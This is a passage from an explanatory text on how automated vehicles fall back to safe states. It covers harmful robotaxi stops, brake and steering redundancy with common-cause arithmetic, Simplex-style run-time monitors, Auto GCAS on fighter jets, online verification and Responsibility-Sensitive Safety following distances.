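In slides from February 2026, NHTSA (2026) counted 303 angled or sideswipe collisions between a vehicle equipped with an ADS and another vehicle going in the same direction. In 94 per cent of them, the other vehicle struck the ADS-equipped one. Where the ADS was driving with no safety driver aboard, about 43 per cent of the vehicles struck were stopped, and others were parked or picking up passengers. Standing still therefore does not end the risk of a collision. Robotaxis stop often, though, and without knowing how long they spend stopped, we can't tell whether an hour standing still is riskier than an hour of driving.

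On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Its software had misread the collision as a side impact.

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, include this incident among cases of harmful stopping, but the dragging happened because the car moved again. The rule "less motion means less risk" would have been correct here. The preference for the roadside over the traffic lane failed, because it is sound for most breakdowns but disastrous with a person under the car. The worked example assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision on the way to the shoulder, but nobody can rely on such a number after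 an impact that the software has misinterpreted.

A safer rule would keep a car still after any collision with a person until someone has checked underneath, unless staying put is clearly worse, as it would be on a railway crossing with a train coming. A proposal on post-collision behaviour in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* addresses part of this problem. It treats moving the vehicle before anyone can verify the state of its ADS as an exception, and would let a suitable user take control or an official such as a police officer drive the car manually.

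In 2026, a robotaxi reportedly stopped in the road near the scene of a shooting in Austin, Texas, and obstructed an ambulance heading there until first responders steered the car away by hand. Tandon and colleagues report that the shooting left three people dead and sent 14 to hospital, but they do not say how long the car obstructed the ambulance or whether the delay affected any patient.

The car hit nobody, so a calculation like the one in the table, which counts only collisions involving the stopped car, would have rated the stop a success. To include the ambulance, designers would have to add the harm that a delay causes to people who may be several streets away. The car cannot detect how badly hurt those people are, but designers can program it to treat a siren or an officer's wave as evidence that blocking the road is harmful. The calculation would then rate a stop that is reasonable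 on an empty street as a poor choice.

UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation*, a draft about instructions from officials, includes "move out of way" among the orders an ADS should be able to detect and respond to. The order may come by lights, sirens, recorded messages or written signs. A manufacturer may also meet the requirement through remote staff or by letting the official drive. Both options are slower than having the car move itself, and letting the official drive can take an ambulance crew away from a patient.

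**Trucks and warning triangles.** US federal rules require the driver of a truck that has stopped on a highway, other than for a normal traffic stop, to put out warning devices within ten minutes. On a divided road, the farthest of the usual three triangles stands 200 feet (61 metres) behind the truck, which gives a driver approaching at 65 mph about two seconds of extra notice. Near a bend or the crest of a hill, the rules require a device up to 500 feet back, which gives about five seconds.

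A driverless truck can pull onto the shoulder perfectly and still be unable to do the protective work that a human driver does on foot after stopping, such as setting out warning triangles. J3016's definition of a minimal risk condition leaves out this work because it describes the condition of the vehicle. Developers have proposed flashing beacons on the cab as a substitute. On a straight road, a bright beacon may be visible from much farther away than a triangle, but beyond a crest, where an early warning is most valuable, the beacon is hidden along with the truck.

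Tandon and colleagues looked for a pattern in such cases by collecting 11 entries from news reports, a legislative hearing, a court case and a transport agency. They classified each as a failure of perception, planning or control, and often as more than one. Seven entries involve control, six involve planning and five involve perception. In one, several robotaxis in Austin pulled over during severe weather in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In another, robotaxis in San Francisco repeatedly stopped in traffic lanes and held up buses and streetcars. Tandon and colleagues also mention stops during a power cut, the kind of event that stranded robotaxis across San Francisco in December 2025.

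Five of the 11 entries come from a single report of one hearing, and one concerns a food delivery robot, not a car. In several others, the problem was how the car drove rather than a stop. One car drove at night without headlights, another drove away from police officers, and others drove through emergency scenes into fallen wires. The labels are also uncertain. A car standing in front of an ambulance may have failed to detect the siren, detected it but planned badly, or been unable to release its brakes, and only the vehicle's records could show which happened.

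A collection of public complaints also leaves out the stops that worked, since a car that pulls over and prevents a crash rarely makes the news. It is good evidence that harmful stops happen in several ways, but it can't show how common they are or whether stopping does more harm than good. Tandon and colleagues conclude that cars should learn to recognise authority, understand spoken and gestured instructions, and accept guidance from people. These abilities would help most when the car is otherwise fit to drive, as the one in Austin may have been, but they wouldn't help a car with a broken driveshaft.

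### Getting a stopped car moving again

Most discussions of the minimal risk condition end when the car stops. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) examine what happens next for private cars driven by an automated driving system. They list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk maneuver, because what can safely be done after the stop depends on why the car stopped.

One group of causes is trouble within the ODD, such as a hardware fault, a lost radio connection, sudden ice or an object on the road. Another is reaching the edge of the ODD, for instance when the driver does not take over in time. The last is anything the designers did not consider or thought too unlikely to matter, including odd behaviour by passengers. Fog that stopped the car may clear within the hour, but a broken sensor will stay broken. If nobody foresaw the cause, it may be hard to tell whether it has gone.

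In Kröger and Brettin's scheme, a remote operator then has three options: leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or move it to a better place. If the car has stopped in a freeway lane, the operator has a strong reason to try to move it to the shoulder. But the connection could drop halfway, the fault could make the car swerve into a faster lane, or the movement could surprise drivers who had been steering around a stationary car. If the car is already on the shoulder, pulling out from a standstill into fast traffic could be more dangerous than staying put, even if the rain that stopped the car has passed and the ADS is working.

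The rules give little guidance on this choice. Kröger and Brettin quote the European Union's requirement that a car leave its MRC only after self-checks, an operator, or both confirm that the cause is gone. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles in March 2026. Under ISO 23793-1, resuming operation must always involve a person. In Germany, the operator reviews manoeuvres that the car proposes and may suggest another. In Switzerland, if the ADS cannot move the car, only a driver on the spot may do so.

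All this works reasonably well when the cause goes away. Kröger and Brettin found no guidance for a car that has to leave the road while its fault remains, and none for partial faults. A car that has lost one of two power supplies may still drive normally, but losing the other could leave it without power. Someone must decide whether ten more minutes of driving is better than ten more minutes on the shoulder, and the regulations currently leave the procedure largely to the manufacturer's operating manual.

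To explore such decisions, Kröger and Brettin drew "scenario trees", which begin with a cause and branch at each yes-or-no question, such as whether the operator can still reach the car. They built trees for five of their reasons, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. The trees can reveal a decision that nobody has planned for, but they contain no probabilities, so they cannot show which choice is safest. In most cases the car could begin its manoeuvre safely and reach an MRC. In some, however, it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or outside its design limits. Many branches ended with the car returning temporarily to traffic, sometimes with part of its ADS still defective.

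An operator may also find that staying and moving are both unacceptably risky. Kröger and Brettin suggest that designers address this before the trip by restricting the ODD to places where the car can make an acceptable stop. This would exclude a long bridge without a shoulder if the car might have to stop on it, even if the car normally crosses safely. The other solution is to build the car so that no likely fault can prevent it from reaching the far side.

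## Redundancy: keeping enough working to carry out the fallback

A car that develops a fault on a bridge can reach the far side only if something else can do the failed part's job. Engineers call this redundancy. In an ordinary car, some of it comes from the driver, who can still turn the wheel or press the pedal by muscle power when the power assistance fails. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) explain in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* that a driverless car has no such backup. Waymo considered the failure rates of available single systems too high to rely on without it, so it specifies a second set of actuators, the devices that physically apply the brakes and turn the wheels.

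### One brake failure, four outcomes

Stolte and colleagues classify a system's response to a fault by whether it stays in a safe state, whether it still does its job, and how well:

- A **fail-operational** system still does its job at least as well as the specification requires of a system with no fault.
- A **fail-degraded** system does the job less well, but still safely.
- A **fail-safe** system stops doing the job and moves to a defined condition that is safe.
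- A **fail-unsafe** system cannot stay in a safe state.

Suppose a car's main brakes fail at 65 mph, and the specification requires braking at 7 m/s², which stops the car in about 60 metres. If a second braking system can also deliver 7 m/s², the brakes are fail-operational. If the second system manages only 3 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 140 metres and the brakes are fail-degraded. Slowing to about 43 mph would bring the distance back to 60 metres, so the car might safely continue at that speed. If it instead uses the weaker brakes to stop on the shoulder, the car as a whole is fail-safe, provided the shoulder is safe enough. With no second system, the car would coast for perhaps a kilometre or more, which is fail-unsafe.

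At that speed, the brakes can't be fail-safe simply by switching off, because the car would keep moving. A fail-safe car therefore needs brakes that are at least fail-degraded. Stolte and colleagues give a similar example in which two motors steer the wheels. A motor that stops applying force when it detects its own fault is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the force the specification requires, and fail-degraded if it can supply only enough to steer safely with reduced performance.

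Many engineers use "fail-operational" more loosely, for a system that keeps enough of its function to reach a stop, so the term can describe a car that can finish its trip or one that can only pull over. Each label also applies only to a stated combination of faults. Car engineers often assume one fault at a time. Brakes that are fail-operational after losing one channel may be fail-unsafe after losing both.

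### What the backups must do, and for how long

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes an automated truck that the company was about to run driverless between Dallas and Houston. The truck has redundant steering, braking, power management, motion management, energy storage, communication and computing. A fault management system runs health checks throughout the truck and matches each failure to a response that engineers chose in advance. If possible, a truck with a fault will drive to a "preferred pullover" on a frontage road to avoid stopping on the shoulder of a busy freeway.

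This preference means the backups must work for much longer. A vehicle braking at 3 m/s² from 65 mph stops in about 10 seconds, but a truck driving at 50 mph takes six minutes to reach a pullover five miles (8 km) away. The table uses these assumed figures, plus a wait of at least 20 minutes for help.

| Function | To stop in the lane | To reach the pullover | While waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 10 seconds | 6 minutes, with repeated use | Parking brake must hold without power |
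| Steering | 10 seconds, to follow the lane | 6 minutes, including the exit | Not needed |
| Computing | 10 seconds, to follow a short path | 6 minutes of full driving | Needed only for communication |
| Sensing | 10 seconds, mainly ahead | 6 minutes, in all directions | Needed if the truck has to move again |
| Power | 10 seconds | 6 minutes | Lights and radio, for 20 minutes or more |

Backup power has to last the longest, because the lights and communications still need it after the vehicle stops. If a battery runs the brakes for 10 seconds and then dies, the truck is left unlit on the road and nobody can contact it.

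On its website, Waymo lists similar backups for its cars. The steering has a second motor with its own controller and power supply, and a full second braking system can stop the car. Two units that measure the car's motion check each other. A second computer runs all the time and brings the car to a stop if it detects that the main one has failed.

A newer computer goes further by having two halves that normally run in parallel as one unit, so that if one has a fault, the other takes over. Waymo (2026) compares this design to two independent engines. If normal driving needs the capacity of both halves, the remaining half will have to drop some tasks or run them more slowly. The computer is fail-operational in the strict sense only if one half can do everything that normal driving requires.

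When little of the vehicle still works, its fallback becomes cruder. According to Webb, Smith and colleagues, a Waymo car with a mild fault can drive itself to a side street and park, but after a total failure its low-level computers simply apply the brakes, which may endanger whoever is behind. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier simulation in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle following. The simulation varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following vehicle reacted, and showed that straight-line braking could be unsafe under its assumptions.

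### What shared causes do to the arithmetic

Aurora says there is a "very small" risk that a system and its separate backup will fail together for the same reason. How much the backup helps depends on how small that risk is.

Suppose a car has two braking channels, and each has a 0.0001 probability of failing in any given hour. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in 100 million. But if 5 per cent of failures come from a cause that disables both channels, such as water in a shared connector, the probability of losing both is about 0.05 × 0.0001, or one in 200,000, which is about 500 times higher. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have a double failure about once every seven years if the failures were independent, but once every five days with the shared cause.

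A third identical channel would reduce the independent part to one in a trillion, but if the shared cause disables all three, the total stays at one in 200,000. Making each channel ten times more reliable would help only if it also reduced the shared failures. For the shared part to be no larger than the independent part, at most one failure in 10,000 could have a common cause. It is hard to imagine demonstrating this for a car's brakes, because testers would have to observe tens of thousands of failures.

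Making two channels different protects a vehicle better than adding a third copy, because different designs are less likely to share a manufacturing defect or a programming error. A faulty software update, which might also reach every other car in the fleet, is less likely to disable a backup that runs different software. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) describes "diverse actuation paths" for steering and braking in the company's robotaxi, meaning that commands can reach the wheels by different routes.

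Physical separation protects against local damage. Two cables in one duct can burn in the same fire, and two halves of a computer that depend on one cooling loop could overheat after a single leak. Zoox (2025), Amazon's robotaxi company, advertises a battery and powertrain with no single point of failure. Axios' *The robotaxi era will require a rethinking of vehicle safety* (2021) reported that the vehicle has two batteries and two motors and can run if one of either fails. These duplicates protect against one broken part, but a single cause could still disable both parts of a pair if they sit close together or depend on the same equipment.

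Zoox uses fault trees to look for shared causes of failure, according to *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), an article written by Zoox and published by CleanTechnica. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as "no braking", and works backwards through the failures that could produce it. If loss of braking requires both channels to fail, the tree has a branch for each. The failure of a power supply that appears on both branches can disable both channels by itself. Zoox also introduces faults into its software and hardware to check whether the vehicle responds as the analysis predicts. These tests can expose a dependency that the analysts missed, but only through faults that someone thought to introduce.

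**Hidden faults.** A backup that a car rarely uses can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the second braking channel fails silently with the same probability of 0.0001 an hour, and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours of driving. On average it will be dead about 5 per cent of the time. The probability that the main channel fails in a given hour while the backup is already dead is then about 0.0001 × 0.05, or one in 200,000. This is as bad as the shared cause in the earlier calculation, even though the two failures are independent. Testing the backup at the start of every ten-hour driving day would cut the probability a hundredfold, to one in 20 million.

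A test of a backup part has to make the part do its job, because a message that the backup controller is switched on doesn't show that it can stop the car. An operator could have each car make its first stop of the day with the backup brakes, or alternate between steering motors. Running both channels all the time, as Waymo's newer computer does, also makes a fault easier to notice. Unnoticed faults are a worse problem for a spacecraft, which may need its backup after years of disuse.

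### Why a second learned model adds less than a second brake

Running the same trained model on two computers protects against a computer fault but not against a mistake in the model, because both copies make the same error when given the same images. In Tempe, a second copy of Uber's software would have discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions at the same moments as the first.

Training a second model separately helps, but usually less than multiplying the two error rates suggests. Suppose each of two models misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both models would miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. But if all the misses fall on the 1 per cent of pedestrians who are hard to recognise, because they are half hidden or wear dark clothes at night, each model misses a tenth of that group. Both would then miss one pedestrian in 10,000, a hundred times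 as many, even if their errors within that group are independent.

Knight and Leveson found the effect in conventional software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The researchers ran every version on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced.

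Learned models can also make the same mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared which images different image-recognition networks got wrong. Networks with different internal designs made highly consistent errors, while the overlap between networks and people was little above chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two language models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Neither study tested driving software, so a car company has to measure how often its own two models fail together by running both on the same difficult road scenes.

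Similar training data is one likely reason for shared errors. Aurora uses test tracks to record people crouching or lying on the road, because its trucks rarely meet them in traffic. Any model trained only on ordinary driving would have few such examples to learn from, whatever its design.

A second system is more useful if it uses different information or solves a simpler problem. A lidar can detect that something solid is in the car's path without classifying it as a pedestrian or a bicycle. Zoox has a separate collision checker that uses its own perception and algorithms to assess whether the main system's planned path is safe. Motional runs an emergency braking system with dedicated sensors alongside its main software. In Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, the car's factory-fitted emergency braking usually avoided hitting the pedestrian, which gives some support for this approach.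 However, the simulations assumed ideal sensors. Even very different sensors can fail together if mud covers them all.

### The case against more redundancy

Every backup costs money, adds weight and uses power. Companies are trying to cut the expense, and Waymo (2026) promotes its sixth-generation system partly for a "streamlined configuration that drives down costs". If backups make a car too expensive to deploy, it can't prevent any crashes. The cost objection is weakest for brakes and steering, where a factory can spread the expense over many vehicles. Daimler Truck has begun supplying its subsidiary Torc Robotics with test trucks that have redundant braking and steering, and it intends to put this version into series production.

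Complexity is a more serious objection, because backups can interfere with the systems they protect. Uber switched off the Volvo's emergency braking partly for this reason. Two channels can also disagree. If one motion sensor indicates that the car is turning and the other that it is going straight, comparing them reveals a fault but not which sensor has it. Engineers then need a third measurement or a reliable self-test. The selector that chooses between channels can also fail, and it may then switch off the healthy one. In an automated driving design that Stolte and colleagues discuss, the part that selects between the normal and emergency paths must be fail-operational.

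More parts also mean more failures, and so more stops. The brake example gives a rough idea of the balance if we assume that losing all braking causes a serious injury one time in ten, and that the car pulls onto the shoulder whenever a single channel fails. For the risk of stopping there, we use the figure from the earlier comparison, 16 serious-injury crashes per 100,000 stops.

| Braking channels | Serious-injury crashes per million hours from losing all braking | From precautionary stops | Total |
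|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | None | 10 |
| Two, with 5 per cent shared failures | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Three, with the same shared failures | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The second channel cuts the risk by about 95 per cent, even though it doubles the number of channel failures. A third identical channel raises the risk slightly, because it causes more stops and does not reduce common-cause failures. If the car could stop only in its lane, the extra stops would matter more, and the totals for two and three channels would be about 1.1 and 1.4. Halving the share of common-cause failures would prevent about 0.25 crashes per million hours wherever the car stopped.

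## Run-time monitors and fallback plans checked in advance

A second set of brakes doesn't help when the first set works but the software fails to apply it. Software that relies on machine learning can make that mistake, and engineers can't test it in every situation beforehand. *Run-time assurance* is a way to use such software anyway. Engineers leave it in control but add a simple monitor that switches control to a simple backup before the situation becomes unrecoverable. They hope that they then have to verify only the monitor and the backup.

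### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of run-time assurance, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts:

- The **primary controller** does the job well, but engineers may be unable to verify it fully.
- The **safety controller** may perform worse, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe from a known set of starting states.
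- The **monitor** watches for an imminent breach of a safety limit.
- The **decision logic** determines which controller's commands reach the machine.

The hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it breaks no safety limit, and *recoverable* if the backup can keep the machine safe from there on. A car one metre from a wall and heading for it at 72 km/h has not hit anything, so its state is admissible, but no backup can prevent the crash. The monitor has to switch while the state is still recoverable, with a margin for how much the state can change before the backup takes effect.

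Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, and its backup brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to act, the primary controller could keep accelerating at 3 m/s² for 0.4 seconds. The car would cover 8 metres in that time and reach 21.2 m/s, from which it needs 45 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup when the lorry is about 53 metres away.

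One formula is enough for a car and a lorry, but on a bend the states from which the backup can recover also depend on steering angle, sideways slip and grip. Engineers often have to approximate the set of these states. One method fits an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each variable, inside the set. Any primary controller may then run as long as the vehicle's state stays inside the ellipsoid. A small ellipsoid is safe but makes the backup take over unnecessarily.

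The decision logic also needs a rule for switching back. If the car in the example returned to its primary controller at 53.1 metres, it could switch between controllers several times a second, so engineers set a stricter limit for returning to the primary controller than for leaving it. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows the return only when the system is safe and stable.

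Other designs correct the primary controller's commands or blend them with the backup's. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), filters that correct commands can chatter, and blended control is hard to certify. Simplex also needs less computation than methods that calculate every reachable state during operation.

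ASTM International, a standards body, published an aviation standard for this approach, F3269, in 2017. The standard first covered unmanned aircraft and later aircraft in general. In its design, a safety monitor and a switch sit between a complex function and the rest of the aircraft, with one or more recovery functions ready to take over. Developers can then concentrate the most demanding verification on those simpler parts, which makes the approach attractive for software that they can't certify by existing methods.

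### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16 fighters since 2014. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Air Force figures on *Auto GCAS*, a web page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilot is the primary controller that nobody can verify, and may be disoriented, fixated on a target or unconscious.

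Auto GCAS continually predicts the aircraft's path from its position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity) until the aircraft is clear, according to Air Force Reserve Command. The pilot can override it.

A jet flying at 250 m/s in a 30-degree dive loses 125 metres of height every second. If rolling upright takes two seconds, the jet loses 250 metres, then about 215 more in the pull-up. The switching boundary is therefore roughly 465 metres above the ground, the lowest height at which the recovery can begin. A pilot who passes out under high g is incapacitated for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). In those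 27 seconds, the jet would lose nearly 3.4 kilometres in the same dive.

The ground-collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest published tally. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave those figures in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The Air Force had already counted 12 F-16s in 2022, along with three F-22s, so either the system has saved no F-16 since then or the tally is out of date. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes only one of the F-22 cases as completely confirmed. That aircraft was about 2,600 feet (790 metres) above the ground when the recovery ended.

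Even the lower count is strong evidence that the design works in service. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these F-16 deaths, but a list of saves can't confirm that figure without a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent.

A system that takes control without good reason would be dangerous in combat, and pilots might switch it off. One of Air Combat Command's design rules is that Auto GCAS should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. The US Navy and Marine Corps checked for false activations in a related system for older F/A-18 jets. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025), one squadron made 32 flights to test dives and recoveries, and another made 16 over flat desert and mountains to check for false activations.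 These and further flights covered 177 test points. Aviation Week reports that the Navy also plans to fit Auto GCAS to its newer Super Hornets and Growlers.

Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment because the ground stays still, a map records its height, and the same manoeuvre works in nearly every case. A car has none of these advantages, since most of what it could hit can move and braking in a straight line may be the wrong response on some streets.

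### Always keeping a way out

Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff, researchers in automated driving, developed a method in which the car computes a new fallback several times a second and never gives up the old one until it has verified the replacement. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) sets out the same reasoning. In each planning cycle, which might last 0.2 seconds, the car does the following:

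1. It starts the cycle with a verified manoeuvre that leads to a safe state, such as a standstill.
2. Its ordinary planner, which may be a learned model, proposes a path. The car takes the first 0.2 seconds of that path and adds a new fail-safe manoeuvre to the end.
3. A verifier computes the area that each other road user could occupy at each moment, and checks that the combined path stays clear of all of them.
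4. If the path passes, the car drives the first 0.2 seconds and keeps the new fail-safe manoeuvre in reserve.
5. If it fails, the car shifts the proposed acceleration towards that of the fail-safe manoeuvre and checks again. If no version passes in time, it carries out the manoeuvre it verified in the previous cycle.

Suppose the planner proposes overtaking a cyclist on a narrow street. The verifier finds that an oncoming van could arrive before the car could finish passing or drop back. The car discards the plan and stays behind the cyclist, because it has already verified that it can slow down there.

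The check does not depend on how the planner produced its proposal. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), Pek, Althoff and colleagues tested the method on critical situations recorded in real urban traffic. The car followed only safe paths, even when its planner ignored other road users. This is good evidence that a verifier can compensate for a very bad planner, but the tests did not cover cases where the verifier receives wrong information about the road.

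The backup controller can be complex if the car checks its output each time. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that run-time checks can replace advance verification of the backup controller. In one case study, groups of simulated F-16s avoided collisions even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally issued unsafe commands.

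### What the proof assumes

The safety argument is a proof by induction. The car starts with a safe fallback plan, and in each cycle it either verifies a new one or uses the one it has. It therefore always has a safe fallback plan, provided that every premise in the table holds.

| Premise | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe start | A verified way to stop exists before the car sets off or the system takes over | Someone switches the system on just behind a braking lorry |
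| Sound prediction | The computed areas contain everything that other road users go on to do | A driver runs a red light that the prediction treated as binding |
| Accurate control | The car follows its planned path to within a known error | Ice cuts braking from 5 to 1.5 m/s², and a 40-metre stop takes 133 metres |
| Correct perception | The car detects every relevant object and allows for what might be hidden | The software misses a pedestrian in the lane |
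| Punctual computing | The check finishes on time in every cycle | The operating system crashes |

The predicted areas grow quickly. A person who can run at 3 m/s could be anywhere within 3 metres after one second and within 9 metres after three. To keep the areas manageable, engineers assume that other road users obey certain rules, such as staying on their own side of a solid line. Pek, Althoff and colleagues therefore promise what they call *legal safety*, meaning that the car will not cause an accident as long as others behave lawfully, though other people can still cause one.

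### A worked following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, turns similar premises into formulas. One gives the minimum distance *d* between a car and the vehicle ahead:

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*c*

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* is the speed of the vehicle in front. The car behind takes time *t* to respond, accelerates at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The vehicle in front brakes at no more than *c*. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

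Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s. The vehicle behind responds in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The vehicle in front may brake at up to 8 m/s².

- During the response time, the car behind covers 10 metres at its original speed and 0.4 more by accelerating. It is now travelling at 21.5 m/s.
- Braking from 21.5 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 57.8 metres.
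- The vehicle in front needs 25 metres to stop.

The minimum distance is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. That is a gap of just over two seconds.

The required following distance depends heavily on the assumed braking. The car behind would need 14 metres if it could guarantee braking at 8 m/s², but 62 metres if it could guarantee only 3 m/s² on a wet road. A manufacturer can therefore make its cars follow closely and still comply with the formula by choosing optimistic values, so the formula is useful to a regulator only if someone also checks those values.

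The vehicle in front can also stop faster than any brakes allow, for example by hitting a stationary lorry. If it stopped instantly, the car behind would need 68 metres to stop. With a gap of only 43 metres and braking at 4 m/s², the car would hit the wreck at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). A longer gap would prevent this crash, but in dense traffic other drivers would keep moving into it, and the car would have to brake each time to restore the distance.

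### Does a monitor make an unverifiable AI safe?

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) claims that Simplex keeps a system under proper control even if the advanced controller has bugs. This is nearly true of Auto GCAS, because its monitor relies on navigation data and a map, not on the pilot's judgement. But in a driverless car, the monitor needs the positions of other road users, which often come from the same learned software that the monitor is supposed to guard against.

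A monitor that uses the car's own perception can miss the same hazards as the car. In Tempe, Uber's software repeatedly predicted that the pedestrian would stay still or move along the next lane. A monitor relying on those predictions would have approved the car's path until the last seconds. If wrong perception caused 40 per cent of a car's dangerous plans, a monitor with the same perception could prevent at most 60 per cent of them, however rigorous the proof that the monitor works.

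The usual safeguard is to give the monitor its own sensors and a simpler task. In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor with a simpler task, called a *dependability cage*, for a driverless parcel van. The cage uses the van's ordinary sensors, so it can still miss whatever they miss. It computes a safe zone ahead of the van from its speed and steering angle. If too many lidar points fall inside the zone, the cage triggers an emergency stop without first classifying the object. It also measures how sharp the camera image is and stops the van if leaves or darkness have blurred it.

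The researchers tested the cage on a one-eighth-scale model car and then on a full-sized electric vehicle on a test track in Germany. The larger vehicle's lidars produced far more data, and sunlight and other conditions added noise, so the team had to filter out "ghost points" and retune the safe zone. Such filters can also discard points from a real object. In the final tests, the researchers drove the vehicle towards a static object at 5 to 20 m/s and covered the camera with a translucent bag, and the cage detected both problems.

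The article reports that the cage requested an emergency stop "1 m before impact". If the request came when the vehicle was a metre away, it was too late, because even with hard braking at 8 m/s², the vehicle would need 1.6 metres to stop from 5 m/s and 25 metres from 20 m/s. The phrase may instead mean that the vehicle stopped a metre short, but the article gives no stopping distances. It also doesn't give the number of runs, misses or false alarms, so the tests are evidence that the design is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

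The team built the logic for switching between driving modes in a form that a *model checker* can verify. A model checker is a program that searches all the states of a design for one that breaks a stated rule. The resulting guarantee assumes negligible delays between the sensors and the software, and between the vehicle and its remote operator. It covers only the switching logic, so it does not guarantee that the lidar will detect a child, for example.

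The 2023 survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* notes that formal verification needs a precise mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do. "Respond sensibly to roadworks" is too vague, unlike "keep this area free of lidar points". Waymo reported no collisions when its cars drove into closed freeway lanes, so a monitor that checked only for collisions might have approved all of those plans. Engineers could add a rule against crossing a row of cones, but the monitor would then have to recognise cones. Each added rule makes the monitor more useful, but also makes it more like the software it checks.

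Other road users sometimes break the rules, so a verifier that considered only lawful movements could prove a plan safe and still repeat Uber's mistake about pedestrians outside crosswalks. Allowing for every possible movement, however, would bring the car almost to a halt. If someone standing one metre from the lane could step into it within half a second, a car with a 0.2-second delay and brakes that deliver 7 m/s² could rule out hitting them only by passing at about 15 km/h or less. It would have to do this for everyone waiting at a kerb.

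One compromise is to assume that everyone will obey the law, and to drop that assumption for anyone who breaks it. This works for a pedestrian who is already several steps into the road, but it does little to protect someone who runs out from between parked cars. RSS makes its assumptions explicit, so regulators and the public can at least debate them. Whether 30 km/h is an acceptable speed past a crowded bus stop depends partly on how much risk people will tolerate for faster travel.

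**Cautious monitors cause needless stops.** Suppose a monitor makes ten checks a second and wrongly triggers once in a million checks. It would needlessly stop a car about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make more than 1,400 false stops a day, and each stop could cause a rear-end collision.

A car can reduce this problem by responding in stages. In the planning method described above, it first tries gentler changes to its acceleration and carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre only if none passes. Designers can also choose how hard the fail-safe manoeuvre brakes. From 20 m/s, braking at 8 m/s² takes 25 metres and braking at 3 m/s² takes 67, so a car that plans for hard braking can get much closer to an obstacle before the monitor intervenes, which makes interventions rarer but more violent. The parcel van has a cruder remedy. When an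 obstacle on a narrow road triggers a stop, a remote operator can relax the safety rule by shrinking the safe zone so that the van can squeeze past.

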